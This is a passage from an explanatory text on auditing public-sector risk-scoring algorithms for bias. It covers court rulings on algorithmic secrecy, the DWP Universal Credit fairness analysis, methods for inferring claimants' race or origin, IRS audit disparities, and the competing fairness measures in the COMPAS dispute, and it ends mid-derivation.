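Campaigners and lawyers often cite four judgments about secret algorithms. Only the Spanish one ordered a government to hand over a system's code.

The oldest is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge refused probation, partly because COMPAS rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because COMPAS's maker keeps the weights secret.

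The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the decision. The court also ruled that a score may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, and that it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Any report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

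The court did not hold that secrecy is harmless, but it did not order disclosure. Loomis could check whether the police had really arrested him twelve times, but not how much each arrest added to his score. One defendant's answers also could not show whether COMPAS misjudges one racial group more often than another. A judge who reads the warning about minorities knows to be careful, but not how far off the score might be.

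The Dutch case concerned SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, which combined files from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy. The state had refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, so the judges could not check its description of how SyRI worked. This counted heavily against the law. The ruling stopped the system, but the model remained undisclosed. The court saw a risk of discrimination because the authorities had used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, but it could not establish whether any had occurred.

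In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that produced the assessment gave only limited explanations and invoked trade secrecy, according to Antunes (2025). In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. The firm did not have to reveal the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been a sufficient explanation. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) advises companies to explain the algorithm rather than disclose it.

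If a firm believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The GDPR covers public bodies too, so this could help someone in Ruth's position in an EU country. But the right applies only to automated decisions, and an agency may reply that a caseworker decides. That reply may fail, because the same court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. Even a good explanation covers only one person's case, so an auditor would need many explanations, or a different legal power, to compare groups.

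Spain's Supreme Court went furthest, in a September 2025 ruling on BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio (2025), the transparency group that brought the case, asked for the program's source code in 2018. It told the court that the program wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. In 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. A lower court thought these documents were enough to see how the program worked. But Civio was looking for errors, where the program departs from its specification, and the specification only describes what the program should do.

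The government argued that releasing the code would infringe its intellectual property and help hackers reach databases with sensitive information, such as whether an applicant was a victim of domestic violence. The Supreme Court found that neither risk justified total secrecy. It noted that the state itself owned the program, that BOSCO's decisions were automatic and came without reasons, and that one error in the code could deny the discount to thousands of people. It added that outside scrutiny might improve security by exposing weaknesses.

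Civio says the ruling now applies to "any, any algorithm" that public administrations use and that affects citizens. That seems too broad, since the court also said that judges must weigh the specific risks in each case. A vendor's fraud score that advises an official would differ from BOSCO in who owns it, what role the official plays and how easily people could cheat it. BOSCO also applies rules that people wrote, so its code contains all of its logic, whereas the code of a learned model may contain only the instructions for training it, with the weights in a separate file. A favourable judgment also takes time to produce results, and at the end of 2025, more than seven years after the first request, Civio still did not have the code.

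### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The usual argument for secrecy, that fraudsters would game a published score, also came up in the SyRI case. It is worth testing properly because it plainly holds for only some information.

According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure can cause serious gaming only if four conditions hold. The system has to rely on imperfect stand-ins for what the agency really wants to know. The disclosed information has to concern something people can change. The change has to be worth the money or effort it takes. And it has to improve a person's score without making them more deserving.

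Asking for the largest possible advance, which adds 0.5 to Ruth's total, is the one feature on her scorecard that meets all four conditions. If she asked for £10 less, her total would fall from −0.5 to −1.0 and her score from 0.38 to 0.27, which is below the threshold of 0.30, and nobody would review her request. A fraudster could do the same and lose only £10, so the agency has a good reason not to publicise this feature. An earlier claim that ended without trouble does not meet all four conditions, because nobody can acquire one quickly. A fraudster would also gain nothing from learning that the label records caseworkers' refusals, or that the system wrongly flags more women than men.

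Cofone and Strandburg would not call it gaming if Ruth lowered her request, because she is honest and would be correcting the system's mistake. They argue that very accurate systems are usually hard to game, because the score depends closely on the truth, and that gaming does little further harm to very inaccurate ones. For systems in between, they accept that secrecy is sometimes the best available choice.

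Their view of inaccurate systems seems too relaxed about fraud, because the people who act on the information may be mostly fraudsters. An honest person who needs money this week is unlikely to study a scorecard, but a gang that files hundreds of claims has good reason to, since it can use any gap it finds repeatedly.

Their more important argument is about who should judge the risk. The agency acts on behalf of the public but has interests of its own and is hard to supervise, which makes this a principal-agent problem. An agency with a careless or biased model benefits from secrecy, as does an agency with a good model that fraudsters want to read, and both will say they fear gaming. Cofone and Strandburg suggest comparing this reason with the agency's conduct. If a system already lets many undeserving claims through and the agency has done little about it, fear of gaming is probably not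 its main motive.

Cofone and Strandburg would require every agency to publish how its system's decisions are distributed across groups and how often the system makes each kind of error for each group, because these figures help neither cheats nor competitors. If the figures showed a large gap between groups, the agency would have to justify it or disclose more, if necessary only to an auditor or another oversight body. One objection is that agencies often don't know their error rates, since they never investigate most people. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an agency with no estimate at all has failed a minimum standard, and that it can at least count the people it flags from each group. That is reasonable if the agency knows which group people belong to.

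Their case is theoretical, but some agencies could measure gaming directly. If DWP published a feature and fraudsters adapted, it would find more fraud among the low-scoring requests in its random control group. France may also provide a test, now that its family-benefits agency has published its current code. If gaming is as serious as agencies fear, the French score should become noticeably worse at identifying the cases it is meant to flag.

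The argument supports hiding a few features from the public while the model is in use, but not from an auditor who has promised confidentiality. It gives no reason to hide the label, the error rates or the origin of the training data.

### When the agency runs the tests

Even a cooperative agency may be unable to hand over its records, because they describe real people's incomes, illnesses and families. A common compromise is for the agency to run the auditor's test itself. The agency provides an empty or invented file with the same columns as the real one. The auditor writes a program that works on this file, and the agency's staff run it on the real records and return only totals, such as how many women the system scored, how many it flagged and how many of those turned out to have done nothing wrong. Something similar happened with the American hospital program, when its manufacturer repeated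 the researchers' analysis.

This arrangement has the opposite weakness to the Independent Monitoring Authority's confidential visit to DWP. The auditor can publish the results but has not seen the records used to produce them. The auditor therefore has to trust the agency to use the right version of the model and a complete file, run the program unchanged, and return all the output.

An honest agency can still give an auditor misleading data. Suppose its program scored 20,000 women and 20,000 men, and flagged 1,000 of the women (5 percent) and 800 of the men (4 percent). Of those flagged, 300 women and 100 men gave up waiting for a review and withdrew their claims. Nobody else withdrew. A staff member preparing the auditor's file naturally includes only completed claims. The file therefore shows 700 flags among 19,700 women and 700 among 19,900 men, or about 3.5 percent for each group. The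 gap has vanished because the file leaves out the people whom the delay hurt most.

The auditor could catch this by asking for the total number of records, which would be 39,600, and comparing it with the 40,000 claims the agency says it received. Other precautions are just as simple. The auditor can include a few invented cases whose scores both sides already know, to confirm that the agency is running the right model. The agency can publish a digital fingerprint of the file and the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters either, so that a later inspector can repeat the test on the same material. Someone from outside the agency, perhaps from the national statistics office, can watch the run.

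None of this fully replaces access to the records. The agency sees every question in advance, which matters if it has something to hide, and each follow-up question requires another round. It will probably also refuse to return very small totals, because a count of two disabled claimants in one village could identify them. This makes the smallest groups, which may be the worst affected, the hardest to check. An agency-run test is good enough for a first check for a gap. If the gap is large, or if the totals do not add up, the auditor has a strong case for seeing the records.

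Whoever runs the tests, an auditor can save months by working out which material a question needs before asking for it:

| Material | Questions it can answer | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: scores and flags for real people | How many people does the system flag, and how close are they to the threshold? | Each person's group, to compare rates |
| Data: the features of each case | Who is in the training file, and who is missing? Which features could act as proxies? | The model, to see whether it uses those proxies |
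| Labels: the recorded outcomes | Who decided each outcome, and on what grounds? Together with the outputs, how often was a flag wrong? | Outcomes for people nobody checked |
| Model: a file that produces scores | Does the score change if only one trait changes? Which features raise it most? | Real records, to count the people affected |
| Code: the instructions for preparing data and training | Did the developers count uninvestigated people as honest? How did they handle gaps in the data? | The weights, if they are in a separate file |
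| Documents: contracts, manuals and test reports | Who chose the label and the threshold? What did the agency test before launch? | Interviews or case files, to see whether staff follow the documents |

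## Establishing which group each person belongs to

Even with real people's scores, flags and outcomes, an auditor can't compare groups without knowing which group each person belongs to. Benefit agencies usually know a claimant's age because it affects the payment, but they don't need race or religion to calculate what someone is owed. Their forms may omit these questions or make them optional, and in Europe privacy law also restricts what they may record. An agency without this data can truthfully say it has found no racial bias even though it had no way to check.

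### What Britain tested in its advances model

Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reports that DWP has assessed its Universal Credit advances model for bias several times since at least July 2023. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an analysis from February 2024 through a freedom-of-information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant differences (too large to put down to chance) for every trait DWP had tested: age, disability, marital status and nationality.

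The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which age groups the model flagged more often, or whether it flagged disabled people more or less than others. DWP had not tested for race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. It still said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" on those grounds, reasoning that its safeguards, such as a human decision in every case, protect all claimants. Such safeguards can limit the harm from a flag, but they don't show that the model flags people evenly.

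DWP also had no agreed threshold for when a difference is too large. The blog post *UK benefits AI system found to show bias* (jmason.ie, 2024) quotes the department's statement that "there is no established numerical or statistical benchmark" for judging differences. The charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* that DWP would not explain how it would conclude that a system was free of discrimination.

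The assessment that DWP published in July 2025 was much more informative. It covered requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and adopted a version of the American four-fifths rule as its benchmark, under which a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 is "notable". But DWP could test only one protected characteristic, age, which it knows because every claimant gives a date of birth. For most others it relies on an optional questionnaire, and it uses the answers only if at least 70 percent of people have answered. Too few of the people flagged by the model had done so for DWP to use their answers.

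DWP therefore tested three substitutes: whether the claim came from a couple, whether the claimant reported an illness, and whether the claimant was a UK national. It says none of them can stand in for a protected characteristic because, for example, a couple may not be married and an illness may not amount to a disability. It also says nationality is not a protected characteristic, which is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the Equality Act, which defines race to include nationality.

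DWP calculated two ratios for each group. One compares how often the model flagged the group with how often it flagged a comparison group. The other compares precision, which is the share of flags that were correct. A flag counted as correct if an official then refused the payment.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio of flags | Ratio of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
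| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers a result good if both ratios point the same way. It accepts that people under 35 were flagged more often because their flags were also correct more often. People over 45 were also flagged more often, but their flags were correct less often, and DWP conceded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, and their flags were correct about as often. The model therefore also sent them to needless reviews more than twice as often per request.

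DWP's rule is too lenient towards the result for couples. The model flagged couples 0.83 times as often as single people, and officials refused flagged couples 0.24 times as often as flagged single people. DWP calls this consistent because both ratios are below 1. Multiplied together, however, they show that flags led to refusals only 0.20 times as often for couples, so the model sends couples to review nearly as often as single people although reviewers find far less to refuse. If more than about 21 percent of the flags on single people are correct, couples face more needless reviews than single people do. DWP does not publish that percentage.

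DWP decided it was reasonable to keep using the model, citing the human decision, the short delay and the model's advantage over random selection. It also pointed out that fraudsters lie about themselves. If someone applies with the stolen identity of a 60-year-old, the request counts towards the 55–65 group. This complicates any audit of fraud, but it can't explain the reviews of older people whose requests officials then approved, unless officials were approving fraudulent requests. DWP promised to retrain the model and measure the disparities by age and nationality again.

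### The position in 2026

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the public was still waiting for details of the retraining. DWP had told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that officials then refused. This weakens the argument that the model's unequal effects are proportionate, which depends on how much fraud it stops. DWP replied that its wider controls had prevented much more. Trendall also quotes an Amnesty International submission suggesting that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using the lack of data as an excuse.

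DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee in July about the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The department's October reply to Parliament included no rates by protected characteristic.

In August the IMA closed its own inquiry with no further action. DWP had assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and the IMA concluded that European citizens with rights under the withdrawal agreements are at no increased risk of disadvantage. The assurance may well be true, but a model can produce the ratio of 2.27 without using nationality. Suppose a model flags everyone whose bank account is less than a month old, and nobody else. If 300 of 10,000 UK nationals and 680 of 10,000 non-UK nationals have such an account, perhaps because many of the second group have recently arrived, the model flags non-UK nationals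 2.27 times as often.

The IMA's conclusion could still be right. Its remit covers citizens of EU countries and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, whereas DWP's figure combines all non-UK nationals. The model may treat Europeans much like British people. A separate ratio for Europeans would show whether it does, but the IMA published none.

DWP is now extending machine learning to a larger group of claimants. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports a test of a model that helps choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether existing claimants are getting the right amount (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that more than two million people will face these reviews by the end of the decade, and that DWP's own analyses of other pilot models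 found disparities too. Those pilots concerned matters such as self-employment, savings and housing (UKAuthority, *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*). DWP can check the new model for bias before expanding the system if it collects data on race and sex from the people in the test. Relying on the optional questionnaire again would probably leave the same gap in the data.

### Asking the people who did not answer

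DWP has good reason to be wary of incomplete answers. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people from two groups of equal size, A and B, and only 600 of those flagged have stated their race, 300 from each group. The two groups look equal in the stated answers, but if the other 400 people all belong to A, the model has flagged 700 people from A and 300 from B. If they all belong to B, it has flagged 300 from A and 700 from B. The true ratio of A's flag rate to B's could therefore be anything from 0.43 to 2.33.

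A better approach is to keep the 600 answers and call 100 of the missing 400, chosen at random, to ask which group they belong to. If 75 say A, then about 300 of the 400 probably belong to A, which makes 600 flags for A and 400 for B, a ratio of 1.5. Allowing for chance in the sample, the ratio is between roughly 1.3 and 1.7, so 100 calls are enough to show a disparity that wasn't visible in the original data.

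This works only if nearly all of the 100 people answer. A claimant whom the department has just investigated may not want to tell it anything more, so a university or statistics office might get more replies, especially if it promises that caseworkers will never see them.

### Linking records at a statistics office

Some countries can establish which group each person belongs to without asking anyone. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency, DUO, gave students a risk score to decide whom to check for wrongly claiming the higher grant for living away from home. The score used the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address, but not migration background. In 2023 journalists reported that the resulting accusations seemed to fall disproportionately on students with a migration background.

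Statistics Netherlands could help because it holds records of where people and their parents were born. The agency sends its scores and decisions to the statistics office, which matches them to its own records and returns only totals for each group, so the agency never learns any individual's origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of more than 250,000 students, which found that the algorithm treated students with a non-European migration background differently from students of Dutch origin. The government apologised in March 2024 and later set aside about €61 million to compensate students.

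Distance from home is a good example of why the linkage was necessary. The system treats a student who moves only a few streets away as suspicious, but families differ in how far their children usually move, and nobody could have worked out the size of the effect from the rules alone.

Holstege and colleagues also tried a method for auditors who have no group data. A program sorts people into clusters with similar features and looks for clusters that the system treats unusually harshly. The method pointed towards the disparity that was already known, but their simulations showed that it can also mislead. The clusters are therefore best used to decide where to look, and the linked data to prove that a disparity exists.

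Linkage can identify only the groups that the statistics office has data on. Dutch records contain countries of birth but not race or religion, so a Black student whose parents were born in the Netherlands is classified as being of Dutch origin. A country without a population register would need to use a census or large survey instead, and some people will be missing from it or have records that can't be matched.

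### Inferring race from a name and address

American auditors often have neither a register nor an answer from the person, so they estimate race from surname and address. The census shows how people with each common surname describe their race, and which races live in each neighbourhood. Bayes's rule combines the two:

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

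Here $r$ is a race, $s$ the surname and $g$ the neighbourhood. Suppose that 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black, and that a certain neighbourhood is home to 0.03 percent of the country's Black residents and 0.01 percent of everyone else. For a person with that name at that address, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.0003}{0.40 \times 0.0003 + 0.60 \times 0.0001} = 0.67$$

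Adding the address raises the probability that the person is Black from 40 to 67 percent. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. It also works poorly where neighbourhoods are mixed and people of different races share surnames, and it cannot identify disability. Officials should not put such a guess in anyone's file, because a third of the people with this result are not Black.

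In an audit, individual mistakes matter less than their effect on the average. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analysed two ways of using the probabilities. The first treats everyone above a cut-off as Black and everyone else as not Black. The second counts each person fractionally, so someone with a probability of 0.67 adds 0.67 of a person to the Black group and 0.33 to the rest. Another method, regression, fits a line to show how steeply the rate of investigation rises with the probability, then extends the line from 0 to 1.

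An example with two sets of 1,000 taxpayers shows how a cut-off and fractional counting behave. In the first set everyone has a probability of 0.8 of being Black, and 800 are Black. In the second everyone has a probability of 0.2, and 200 are Black. Suppose first that the tax agency concentrates on certain neighbourhoods, and so audits 10 percent of the first set and 5 percent of the second, regardless of race within each set. It audits 90 of the 1,000 Black taxpayers and 60 of the 1,000 others, a true gap of 3 percentage points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor counts everyone in the first set as Black and no one in the second, and reports a gap of 5 points, whereas fractional counting gives the correct 3.

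Suppose instead that the agency audits 12 percent of Black taxpayers and 6 percent of other taxpayers in each set. The true gap is 6 percentage points, but the auditor can see only the overall audit rates, which are 10.8 percent for the first set and 7.2 percent for the second.

| What drives the audits | True gap | Cut-off | Fractional counting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 3.0 points | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
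| Race only | 6.0 points | 3.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Fractional counting fails in the second case because it gives people with the same name and address the same weights, although the agency is treating them differently according to race. Chen and colleagues derived the error exactly. If $Y$ is 1 for an audited person, $A$ is 1 for a Black person and $Z$ is the name and address, the estimated rate for Black people is off by

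$$-\frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, A \mid Z)]}{P(A=1)}$$

In the second case the error is −1.92 percentage points, so an auditor would estimate the Black audit rate at 10.08 percent instead of 12. On real mortgage applications, when race was inferred from location alone, using a cut-off usually exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that varied greatly with the cut-off chosen. Fractional counting tended to understate the disparity.

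### Race and tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race or use it to select returns for audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) inferred race from first names, surnames and addresses. From data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, they concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers.

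The range comes from the weaknesses of the two estimates. Fractional counting gives the lower figure and regression the higher one. The true figure lies between them if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with similar names and addresses, and if people of the same race face more audits when their names and addresses suggest they are Black. The researchers checked these conditions in North Carolina, where many voters state their race when they register. A range checked this way is much stronger evidence than a single estimate, although conditions that hold in North Carolina might not hold everywhere.

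Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. To find out why, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. Black claimants faced more audits when the aim was to avoid audits that find nothing, or to catch wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, but not when it was to find the most unpaid tax. Like the hospital program that predicted cost, the system could disadvantage Black people through its choice of target, without any information about race.

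In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. In September he announced that the IRS would greatly reduce audits by post that focus on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other credits, and would test changes to how it selects them. The inference about race was good enough to support a change in national policy, though it would be unreliable for any one taxpayer.

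### Small groups and combined traits

Even complete data can leave an auditor unsure about a small group. If a model flags 5 percent of people in general and 4 of the 40 members of one group, the group's rate is double, but a result at least that high would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time. If the model flagged 40 out of 400, a rate that high would very rarely occur by chance. Combining several years of data helps, as long as the agency did not retrain the model in between.

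A very large gap matters even when the group is small. DWP advises caution about the figures for claimants aged 66 and over because they made up only 0.1 percent of its data. These claimants are unusual, since people that age are mostly ineligible for Universal Credit unless they have a younger partner or have moved from the older tax credits. But Big Brother Watch counts almost a million requests a year, so 0.1 percent is still nearly 1,000 people. The ratio for this group was 49, and although the exact number may be unreliable, there is little doubt that a large difference exists.

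Testing one trait at a time can also hide differences between smaller groups. Suppose a model flags 2 percent of British women, 8 percent of British men, 8 percent of foreign women and 2 percent of foreign men, with 1,000 people in each group. It flags 5 percent of women, men, British people and foreign people alike, so separate tests of sex and nationality find no difference. DWP could not examine combinations of protected characteristics because it had data on only one. Auditors with data on more will soon have too few people in each group, since nine traits with two values each make 512 combinations. It is sensible to choose a few combinations in advance, based on complaints or on how the features work, and to test those properly.

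### When the law allows sensitive data

The GDPR prohibits using "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023), in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, argued that this often prevents an organisation from checking its system for ethnic bias. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so the prohibition does not justify failing to test for bias on those grounds.

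The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created an exception for high-risk systems, which include many that decide on public benefits. It lets the provider, meaning the system's developer, use special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must also restrict and document access to the data, share them with no one else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends.

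An agency that builds its own model can use this exception, but one that buys a model is normally only a deployer, and the exception in the 2024 text does not mention deployers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category. A serious argument against making the exception too easy to use is that collecting everyone's ethnicity to test for discrimination also gives an agency the means to discriminate, and a leak could do lasting harm. Linking the data at a statistics office avoids much of this danger because the agency receives only totals.

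Britain already has a broader exception. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, as long as they do not use the data to make decisions about the individuals concerned. DWP's main obstacle is therefore that too few claimants have answered its questions, and it could try to increase that number.

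## Choosing a measure of unfairness

An auditor who knows which group each person belongs to can compare the groups in several ways, and these can give opposite results. DWP's model flagged couples slightly less often than single people, but its flags on couples were correct far less often. In the best-known dispute about a government algorithm, two sides used real figures from the same county's records of COMPAS scores to reach opposite conclusions about whether the tool was biased against Black defendants.

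### Five measures from one table

Suppose a court scores 1,200 defendants from group A, flags everyone above a threshold as high risk, and waits two years to see which of them the police arrest again.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| No new arrest | 280 | 320 | 600 |
| Total | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |

The base rate is 600 out of 1,200, or 50 percent. The other measures divide the numbers in different ways:

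- The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the system flags, which is 700 out of 1,200, or 58 percent. The selection rate ratio divides this by another group's rate. If the court flags 35 percent of group B, the ratio of A to B is 1.67.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the system flagged anyway, which is 280 out of 600, or 47 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the system failed to flag, which is 180 out of 600, or 30 percent.
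- Precision is the share of flags that were correct, which is 420 out of 700, or 60 percent.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that were wrong, because both are based on the same 280 people, who were flagged but had no new arrest. They were 47 percent of everyone without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate, and 40 percent of everyone flagged, which is the share of flags that were wrong.

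A score is calibrated across groups if, among people with the same score, the outcome being predicted is equally common in every group. In group A, 60 percent of flagged people and 36 percent (180 out of 500) of the rest are arrested again. If "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only two scores, calibration requires both percentages to be the same in group B, whereas equal precision requires only the 60 percent to match.

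The selection rate ratio is the only one of these measures that an auditor can calculate without knowing what happened to people afterwards. But it depends on which result the auditor counts. If a system flags 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, the ratio of flag rates is 2.0, which looks serious, while the ratio of the shares not flagged is 98 to 99, which looks negligible. In a fraud check, the auditor should count flags, because claimants are affected when they are flagged.

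Ferrara points out that a fixed cut-off such as the four-fifths rule also ignores the size of the groups. In two groups of 100,000, flag rates of 5.0 and 4.5 percent give a ratio of 1.11, which passes, even though 500 more people in one group face a review and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. In two groups of 40, three flags against two give a ratio of 1.5, which fails because of one person. Ferrara recommends testing whether chance could explain the gap and calculating the smallest gap the test could detect in groups of that size.

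### What ProPublica found in Broward County

COMPAS, the tool used in Loomis's case, comes from equivant, a company then called Northpointe. It gives defendants scores from 1 to 10, which the company labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). Separate scores cover the risk of any new offence, of a violent one, and of failing to appear in court. According to the company's guide for practitioners, the score for any new offence predicts a new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

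ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, tested the scores in Broward County, Florida, which it chose partly because of the state's strong open-records laws. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office provided scores for 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014, and the reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of the 400 matches they checked.

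ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if a new offence, other than a traffic ticket, led to a jail booking within two years. It counted both medium and high COMPAS scores as "higher risk", because the guide from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, said that supervision agencies take more interest in these than in low scores. After ProPublica removed people with less than two years of records, 7,214 people remained.

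| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Critics thought that counting medium scores set the threshold too low, but the ratio was larger when only high scores counted, with false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants.

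Part of the gap arises because the Black defendants had more previous arrests on average and the tool takes criminal history into account. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at people without a new arrest and found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge.

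### Northpointe's reply and the later criticism

Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. About 60 percent of defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again, whether they were Black or white. The company called the pattern in the errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ. Flores and two colleagues, who also defended the tool, checked its calibration by race and found it sound.

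ProPublica answered that this was the judge's point of view. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system might be unbiased from that point of view but biased from the defendant's. Precision does reflect what a judge sees, because it is calculated among people who were flagged. A defendant who knows he will not reoffend wants to know his chance of being flagged anyway, and the false positive rate measures this among all the people who will not reoffend.

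The two are easy to confuse. The same answer mistakenly described the 45 and 23 percent as shares of higher-risk defendants whom the tool had misclassified, but they are shares of the defendants without a new arrest. In fact, 37 percent of Black and 41 percent of white higher-risk defendants had no new arrest, so by that measure the error rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

ProPublica also argued that COMPAS put too many Black defendants and too few white defendants in the higher-risk category. Among Black defendants, 59 percent were in that category but only 51 percent were arrested again. Among white defendants, 35 percent were in it and 39 percent were arrested again. This argument is weaker because it depends on where the threshold is set. Only 1,403 of the 7,214 defendants had high scores. If only those defendants had counted as higher risk, the category would have included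 too few Black defendants as well.

Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which the county had scored people and found a more basic problem. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The reporters had dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. As a result, the file wrongly included 998 people, all with new arrests.

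| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, all defendants | 45% | 36% |
| Precision, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Precision, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 45% | 45% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23% | 23% |

Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rates, because they involve only people without a new arrest, and the mistake concerned only people with one. The false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The correction weakens Northpointe's defence more, because almost half of the defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest, and precision now differs by about six points between the groups instead of four. Northpointe had used the same file for its reply without noticing the problem, as had many academics. An auditor can guard against this mistake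 by plotting the dates of the cases separately for each outcome.

The argument about race also drew attention away from a clearer failure of calibration. ProPublica estimated that, among defendants with high scores, 61.2 percent of the men but only 47.5 percent of the women reoffended within two years. A judge who assumed that men and women with the same score posed the same risk would have overestimated the risk from women. Northpointe sold a version of the tool for women, but Broward County did not use it.

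### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were arguing over numbers that a single equation ties together. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, and write PPV for precision and FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates. In this group $pN$ people have a new arrest, and the system flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them, which gives

$$pN(1-\text{FNR})$$

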